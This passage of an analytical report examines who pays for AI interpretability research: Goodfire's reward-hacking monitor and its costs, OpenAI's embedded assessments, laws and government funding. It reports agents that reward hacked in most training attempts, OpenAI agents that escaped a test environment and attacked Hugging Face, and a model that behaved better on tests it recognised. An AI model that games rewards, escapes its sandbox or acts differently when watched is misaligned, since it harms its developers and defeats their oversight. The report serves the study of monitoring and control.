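If these methods work on large models, they would be valuable to any AI company. Goodfire expects them to let a model learn from fewer examples, because a written comment from an expert contains much more information than a single score. But Booth notes that Goodfire had tested its November 2026 training technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Goodfire expects larger models to have clearer internal concepts, and Cammarata's results offer some support for this.

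A customer might also get the same result more simply. According to Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to particular training data in related work, and found that filtering out the data had roughly the same effects as changing the reward, including about as much unintended damage. So the commercial value may lie in finding the bad data rather than in an elaborate way of cancelling its effects.

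### What a cheap monitor is worth

In October 2026 Goodfire launched a monitoring tool on Baseten, a platform that runs AI models for other companies. Monitoring 1,500 sessions with the tool reportedly cost $51, about 78% less than the $233 for the alternative, which was presumably a second language model reading the same sessions. The tool reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of safe ones.

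The saving matters because AI agents produce so much text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At the two Baseten prices, checking that many transcripts would cost about $16 million or $75 million if they were about as long as the test sessions.

But a false-alarm rate of 8.7% would flag about 42 million of them even if every one were safe. How useful a flag is depends on how common bad sessions are. If p is the fraction of sessions that are bad, then

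chance that a flagged session is bad = 0.94p ÷ (0.94p + 0.087(1 − p))

For 10,000 sessions, this gives:

| Bad sessions | Bad sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,700 | 435 | 92% |
| 10% | 940 | 783 | 55% |
| 1% | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 869 | 1% |

A company whose agents misbehave in 1% of sessions would have to check about 955 flags to find 94 real problems. If each check took $5 of a person's working time (an invented figure), checking would cost nearly $4,800, most of it spent on false alarms, while the monitor itself would cost only $340. An alternative that cost $1,553 for the same sessions would be cheaper overall if it caught as many bad sessions and its false-alarm rate was more than about 2.5 percentage points lower.

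The customer could also run the probe on every session and the expensive method only on the sessions the probe flags. At the same prices, that would cost about $490 for 10,000 sessions, less than a third of the cost of using the expensive method on all of them. It would miss the 6% of bad sessions that the probe misses, plus any that the expensive method wrongly clears.

False alarms are less of a problem during training, where cheating is common. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking (cheating to get a reward) in 50–96% of attempts. If the monitor performed equally well on those tasks, at least 92% of its flags would be correct. The best customers for such a tool may therefore be companies that train models, rather than the much larger number that only use them.

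Goodfire also has many competitors, most of which do not look inside the model. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has backed 106 companies linked to monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research, one of Ember's early partners, launched a monitor called Watcher in February 2026 that checks a coding agent's next action before it happens. Its fast general filter passes suspicious activity to a more specialised check, much like the combination described above. Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company called Embroidery, considers written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, while the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed records of network activity. Goodfire's advantage is that internal signals should be harder to fake than behaviour. It reports that its probes catch some cheating that monitors of written reasoning miss.

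### Whether customers pay for the research that safety funders want

Commercial work can help safety research even if the customer has no interest in safety. Rakuten's detector had to learn from made-up examples and then work on real ones. Researchers trying to detect deception face the same difficulty, because they have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative. Goodfire's reward-hacking signal also came from simple artificial examples of code.

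The same people often do both kinds of work. Atticus Geiger, whose research group received the Open Philanthropy grant, co-wrote Goodfire's reward-hacking study. Sharkey develops parameter decomposition at Goodfire, and Goodfire's essay on designing models lists a version of this method among the tools the company needs.

Customers and safety funders still want different things. A retailer wants to catch a known and fairly common problem at a reasonable price, while a safety funder may care most about a failure that has never happened, and nobody can bill a customer for work on that. Schmidt Sciences is willing to fund evidence that interpretability methods don't work, but a company selling those methods has less reason to look for it. A customer who is satisfied with a probe also doesn't need a complete account of the network, so commercial demand favours the partial methods Google DeepMind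 now prefers over the ambitious ones it gave up.

Commercial work can also give the public less access to findings than philanthropic work, since a philanthropy would usually ask for publication. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work inside OpenAI will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will publish some of what it finds.

The largest conflict is over using interpretability in training, because Amodei wanted to keep it as a separate test for the finished model. Goodfire suggests using one set of techniques to train and another to test. This should help if the techniques have different weaknesses, but two probes that rely on the same kind of signal could miss the same problem.

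### The objection that it speeds up AI

Commercial success for interpretability would add to Segerie's worry that it speeds up AI development. plex points out that techniques for making AI obey its users helped the industry grow, because ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly without being helpful. Booth writes that people hailed one such technique, training on human ratings, as a safety breakthrough in 2022. plex advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

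According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah replied that any extra speed would come with models that developers understood better. Goodfire's plans partly fit this reply, because it expects the same methods to make training more efficient and to give developers control over what a model learns. But Olah was choosing between deliberate design and automated search, while Goodfire wants to combine them by leaving most of the learning to automated training and stepping in only to select what the model keeps. The extra speed could therefore come without much of the understanding, since a company could use this approach to train a better coding model on less data while understanding little else about it.

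So far the objection is mostly about interpretability's possible future effects. The leading models improved rapidly before Goodfire had tested its training methods on any model near their size.

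## Incidents, law and government programmes as sources of demand

A developer can sell a model for years without knowing why it behaves as it does. That ignorance becomes expensive when the model causes harm, because the developer may have to shut it down, answer regulators and persuade customers that the problem won't return. Laws can impose similar costs before anything goes wrong. This gives payers a possible reason to fund interpretability that doesn't depend on progress in the research:

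1. Failures and legal duties make it costly not to know how a model works.
2. Payers expect interpretability to reduce this cost.
3. They therefore spend more on it, even without new evidence that it works.

Payers can often reduce the cost of incidents in other ways, such as stricter security or more testing, so an incident may raise spending on safety without adding much funding for interpretability. Spending may also fall once people stop worrying about the incident.

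### How a breach changes the calculation

For a company worried about incidents, the yearly value of interpretability research is roughly

value = chance of an incident × cost of the incident × fraction of that cost the research would prevent

Suppose, using invented figures, that managers see a 5% chance each year of an incident costing $400 million, and think a research team would prevent a tenth of that cost. The team is worth 0.05 × 0.1 × $400 million = $2 million a year to them, so they don't hire it if it costs $5 million a year. After a serious breach, they raise their estimate to 25%. The team is now worth $10 million a year and they hire it, although its methods are no better than before. If two years without a serious incident bring the estimate down to 10%, the team is worth only $4 million a year and the managers have a reason to let it go.

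The breach also makes rival measures more valuable. Tighter limits on what AI agents can reach over a network might cost $15 million a year and prevent 40% of the expected cost of incidents. They were worth $8 million before the breach and are worth $40 million after it, so the managers will probably pay for them first. The expected cost of incidents then falls from $100 million to $60 million, which reduces the research team's value from $10 million to $6 million, only just enough to justify hiring it.

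Figures from the first year after an incident can't show whether spending has risen for good. Suppose two companies each spent $10 million a year on interpretability before a breach. One spends $30 million in the year after it and then returns to $10 million, while the other goes up to $14 million and stays there. Both spend $70 million over the five years after the breach, but only the second is still spending more than before at the end. Permanent staff, multi-year contracts and renewals after a quiet period are better signs of a lasting rise than a large sum announced soon after an incident.

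### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The clearest real case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Information reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how their AI had caused security breaches.

A senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial deal, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a report by The Information, which IT之家 relayed. The companies did not agree on a purchase, and Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent. A proposal from one executive is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have paid than a formal offer would be.

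Even if the figure is right, it overstates what OpenAI was willing to spend on interpretability research. The figure is more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February and about 24 times all the money the company had raised. It would cover a research budget of $50 million a year for a century. A buyer at that price would be paying for researchers who are hard to hire, for a product, and perhaps for control of a supplier that competitors could otherwise use. The money would go to Goodfire's shareholders, and the company's research budget might not change.

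The agreement that OpenAI and Goodfire did reach is better established, because both companies announced it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will work with the company's internal models and systems on quite different tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
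| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve alignment | Activity inside models during training |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and monitoring |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests, their results and data on behaviour |

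Only Goodfire's task centres on what happens inside the model. IT之家 describes its focus as model forensics, the analysis of a model's internal computation to trace known risks and odd behaviour during training. The other three will mostly study behaviour and the tests or monitors meant to catch problems, although Apollo could also use its access to checkpoints to look inside models. OpenAI's response to the summer's incidents therefore included interpretability but did not prioritise it over other kinds of assessment.

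### Assessment or contract work

Goodfire's results will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. This kind of demand could last longer, because a company that uses outsiders' tools to fix its training runs has a reason to continue for as long as the tools work, whereas one that hires outsiders to reassure the public may stop when the public loses interest.

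Critics have focused on the first purpose. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

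Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since the start-up promises "deep access" without defining it. The criticism is fair if Goodfire's job is to inform the public, but matters less if it is to help OpenAI's researchers, who can give Goodfire more access when a problem requires it. Either way, outsiders cannot tell from such vague terms whether OpenAI has bought a few months of advice or a large research programme.

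The other agreements are short. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If OpenAI lets such agreements lapse in a year with few incidents, November's announcement will look like a temporary rise in demand. A paid renewal of Goodfire's work would be good evidence of lasting demand, especially if no new incident preceded it.

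### What else could explain it

The incidents are the most obvious explanation for the summer talks, but by November there were other possible influences. Altman had taken a particular interest in Cammarata's research on neurons. He had also promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several technology companies. Altman's promise and the accord came after the summer, so they can't explain why the talks started, but they could well explain why OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors at once.

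Incidents also lead companies to spend money in other fields. OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. This fits the invented example, in which managers buy ordinary security before research. But it isn't clear evidence, because OpenAI had also found a recording device that an engineer had planted in one of its conference rooms, which would make any company want security experts.

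The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why developers might want new methods. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

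A fast probe that flagged suspicious moments could have helped to narrow down the material. But the investigation also exposed a problem that interpretability may not solve soon. One of the researchers said that the field lacks good ways to understand what AI systems are doing, and what they are aiming at, when many of them work together. Most interpretability research studies one model at a time. Even if investigators could explain each agent's activations, they might still not know how hundreds of agents came to cooperate.

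### Whether the law requires anyone to look inside

A legal duty could make companies spend permanently on interpretability, rather than only while they are worried, but only if interpretability is a good way to meet the duty. Suppose a company can satisfy a regulator with black-box tests for $1 million or an interpretability study for $4 million (these figures are also invented). If it cares only about compliance, it will choose the tests. Otherwise, it will choose the study only if it expects at least $3 million of other benefits, such as a better model.

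The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, developers of AI for uses such as credit scoring will have to make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Because this duty concerns outputs, a developer could probably meet it with clear instructions, accuracy figures, and an explanation of each decision from a black-box technique like LIME or SHAP. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the main elements. Someone refused a loan would want to know which parts of the application counted against them, and would have little use for a diagram of the model's internal circuits.

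For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including "adversarial testing", which testers can do by trying to make the model misbehave. If interpretability became a standard part of good evaluation, "state of the art" might come to include it, and the duty could grow stronger without any change to the law. That would depend on researchers agreeing that interpretability methods add something to evaluations, and they don't yet agree.

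The White House Accord is no more specific. ITPro quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as one to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor can judge a control without explaining how the model works, for example by planting bad behaviour in test sessions and counting how often a monitor flags it. OpenAI says all four of its new agreements support this commitment, although only Goodfire's centres on model internals.

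| Duty or proposal | What it asks for | Could black-box methods be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Output that users can interpret | Probably |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Up-to-date evaluation and adversarial testing | Yes, for now |
| White House Accord, as OpenAI describes it | Independent assessment of safety controls | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed disclosure rule | A public account of safety practices, including any use of interpretability | Yes, but the company would have to admit it |

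Amodei's proposal would pressure companies through embarrassment. A developer could comply by disclosing that it does not use interpretability, and then explain this to its customers.

A law could create stronger demand by requiring a result that black-box methods cannot deliver. Developers might have to show that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to showing this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got a perfect score on tests it could recognise, and Anthropic used steering to help correct for that. Such a rule wouldn't need to mention interpretability, and companies could use a cheaper method if anyone found one.

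Legal risk can also reduce demand for interpretability tools. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a company facing such a case had released a model despite a warning from a probe, the record of that warning could help the other side in court. The company's lawyers might then prefer fewer tools that produce such records, unless the law also treated failing to check for problems as negligence.

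### What the National Science Foundation paid for

Governments can also pay for the research themselves. *Trust Issues*, a study of American research grants by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, is a rare attempt to measure how much of this money reaches interpretability. It covers the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency's main funder of AI research, in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

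The group searched the NSF's public database for AI-related keywords and found about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not really about AI. It read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of 100 from each year, removed the grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by hand according to their main purpose. The interpretability category included both methods for explaining existing models and new models that are easier to explain, so it is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

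| Main purpose of the grant | Share of AI grant money, 2018–2022 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None clear |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | None clear |
| Privacy | Under 1% at first, 5–6% or more by the end | Strong growth |

The four purposes together received about 10–15% of the money in most years. Counting grants with one of these as a secondary aim raises the figure to about 18%.

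The NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If interpretability's 2% share held across the agency, interpretability research received about $16 million a year. That is a little more than the $10 million to $13 million estimated for model transparency in Open Philanthropy's entire 2025 call, and the NSF's money came every year. But the two funders supported different kinds of work. One of the study's examples of an interpretability grant is a project to find out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly, which Open Philanthropy's call was not designed to support.

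The Federation of American Scientists asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously, with good reason, because the sample is small. If half of the sampled grants, or 50 a year, were about AI and all were the same size, interpretability's 2% would be one grant a year. If the true share doubled, the sample might contain one more grant a year, a difference that chance could easily hide or produce. Over five years, interpretability would have five grants out of 250, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.7% to 4.6%, or roughly $5 million to $37 million a year.

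The study's results therefore rule out a very large increase in interpretability grants, but they are consistent with either slow growth or no growth. The study also ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the NSF funds now.

The study shows that a government can call a research area a priority without giving it a larger share of funding. The government's AI research plans of 2016 and 2019 both called trustworthy AI a crucial objective, yet the share of funding going to such research showed no clear trend from 2018 to 2022. Privacy research grew strongly within that share, and the study could not determine why. Programmes with trustworthiness as their stated subject received only about $20 million a year. Most of the support came through ordinary grants with aims such as privacy, so a list of named programmes would have missed it.

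### From a recommendation to an appropriation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme to develop interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan did not set a budget, and the White House cannot appropriate money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* lays out the steps between such a recommendation and a grant:

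1. The National Science and Technology Council names interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research.
2. The White House budget office tells agencies to align their budgets with that plan.
3. DARPA, the NSF and others write budget requests.
4. Congress reviews the requests and appropriates the money.
5. The agencies announce programmes and choose projects.

Interpretability can fail to get funding at any of these steps. An agency might satisfy the budget office by relabelling existing work, or Congress might cut the whole request. If each of the last four steps had an 80% chance of success, the first step would lead to new research money only 41% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to count a recommended programme as funding before an agency has made awards.

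The memo's case for federal money is mainly about adoption. It cites the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that if AI systems prove unpredictable, leaders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them. An army that can't tell when a model will fail may leave it unused, however capable it is. According to the memo, interpretability should also help models forget secrets memorised from their training data. Such secrets are a real worry for a defence ministry, but Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at this task, among others.

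Grants are only one of the tools it proposes. The government could offer tax credits, or promise in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard. Agencies could sign research agreements under which security experts look for weaknesses in a model and interpretability researchers try to repair them. They could also favour interpretable systems when they buy AI, by adding an allowance for ignorance to the price:

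adjusted cost = price + allowance for what nobody understands about the system

In an invented example, one system costs $10 million and needs an allowance of $3 million, while a more interpretable one costs $12 million and needs $0.5 million. The agency would choose the second because its adjusted price is $12.5 million, against $13 million for the first. This could be a powerful incentive, because a developer would earn money from interpretability on every sale to the government and not only from a research grant.

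Someone would have to set the allowance, however, and the memo acknowledges that it is currently difficult to rank systems by interpretability. Without a trusted ranking, developers would have a reason to produce explanations that look good to a purchasing officer. The memo suggests that standard measures and benchmarks could come first, perhaps from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lee Sharkey, one of the people thanked for comments, would be an obvious person to consult, but he works at Goodfire, which would benefit if the government became an early customer for interpretability platforms.

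### Computing time as a public subsidy

Governments can also support research by providing computing power. In early 2024, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, led by the NSF, began giving researchers access to chips, data and models that universities struggle to afford. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the government in *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) to make research on explaining AI decisions a priority for the resource, and supported a bill that would make the resource permanent.

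The federal government put in $30 million. Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits, Nvidia $30 million in support and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Together, the companies offered up to $51 million, or $1.70 for every federal dollar. The group calls this a force multiplier. The real multiplier is probably smaller, because credits valued at their selling price cost a company less than that if some of its chips would otherwise have stood idle.

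None of this money was set aside for interpretability. The initial priorities were safe and trustworthy AI, human health, and environment and infrastructure, and interpretability would fit only under safe and trustworthy AI. This kind of computing would help academics who want to train sparse autoencoders on large open models. It would do less for research on private models, because extra chips don't give a university access to those models' activations.

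### Programmes end and labels change

The strongest reason to doubt that governments will fund interpretability research steadily is that they have lost interest before. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme paid research teams to develop models that could explain their decisions while remaining accurate, so that users would know when to trust them. Much of the work followed the older approach of explaining one prediction at a time. The programme had a fixed term, as DARPA's programmes normally do, and a few years after it ended the Federation of American Scientists asked Congress to fund interpretability research at DARPA and elsewhere.

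A programme can succeed even if it is temporary. Four years is longer than a start-up's venture funding usually lasts, and much longer than the stays that Apollo and Transluce have agreed with OpenAI. Students who train on a government grant can also keep working in the field afterwards. But hiring permanent staff for a temporary programme is risky for a university, so careful universities will hire fewer. The research resource has the same problem while it remains a pilot.

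The terms that attract public money also change. DARPA paid for "explainable" AI, the NSF's strategy emphasised "trustworthy" AI, and the Action Plan recommends "interpretability". The two publications from the Federation of American Scientists show how quickly advocates adjust. The earlier one discusses interpretability alongside fairness and privacy, as research to benefit Americans' wellbeing. The later one presents it as a way to keep the country's technological lead and cites the Trump administration's national security goals. Different people may have written them, and both arguments can be true, but the research they describe overlaps much more than the reasons they give for it.

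Interpretability has some protection from changes in political fashion because its supporters can describe it as fairness, safety, science or military advantage. At least one of these is likely to appeal to whichever party is in power. But each description favours different projects. An official worried about fairness might fund explanations of loan decisions, while one worried about military rivals might fund work on secrets that models have memorised. A researcher halfway through a long study of circuits would have to persuade both to fund it.
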